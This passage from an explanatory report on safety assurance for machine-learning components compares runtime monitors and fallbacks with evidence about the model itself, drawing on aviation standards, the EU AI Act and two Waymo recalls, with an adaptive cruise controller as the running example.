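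For aircraft, ASTM F3269 essentially describes the Simplex arrangement. EASA, the European aviation regulator, proposes "learning assurance", which is planned work to show that the data represent the operating domain and that the trained model performs well on new data. ED-324/ARP6983, a joint European and American document, sets out a similar development process for models whose training ends before they enter service.

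The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have risk management, suitable data, activity logs, human oversight, and adequate accuracy and robustness. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses, including safety components in electricity supply, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. The Act leaves cars and aircraft mostly to their own legislation, so its requirements would apply to the cruise controller only through future vehicle rules.

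The main argument for accepting a bounded part is that the evidence for the check remains valid when the network changes. That evidence also concerns what the car does, which is what matters to people on the road. Zheng and colleagues argue that even a proved property of a model is useful only when it connects to a requirement of the whole system. They propose written contracts between the parts, stating for example the conditions in which a perception network should work and how it must report uncertainty. These contracts would have version numbers and be updated along with the model.

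The argument for evidence about the model is strongest where no simpler component can check the model's output. A monitor can limit an acceleration command, but it cannot respond to a closed lane if it relies on a camera network that failed to report the closure. Poor models also trigger the fallback more often, and every takeover carries some risk. However, good records of data and training are only indirect evidence. They can show that the developer collected images of wet roads at night, but not that the network misses fewer than one car in a million in those conditions.

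Waymo's two recalls show why neither approach is enough for a whole vehicle. In one, a car detected floodwater and drove on. A simple rule against entering detected floodwater could have stopped it, but good evidence about flood detection would not have. Such a rule would not have helped the cars that failed to recognise a construction zone. For the cruise controller, an assessor could therefore accept the driving network with fairly little evidence about its training if the monitor and fallback are sound, but should require much more evidence about any camera network that supplies the monitor's measurements.
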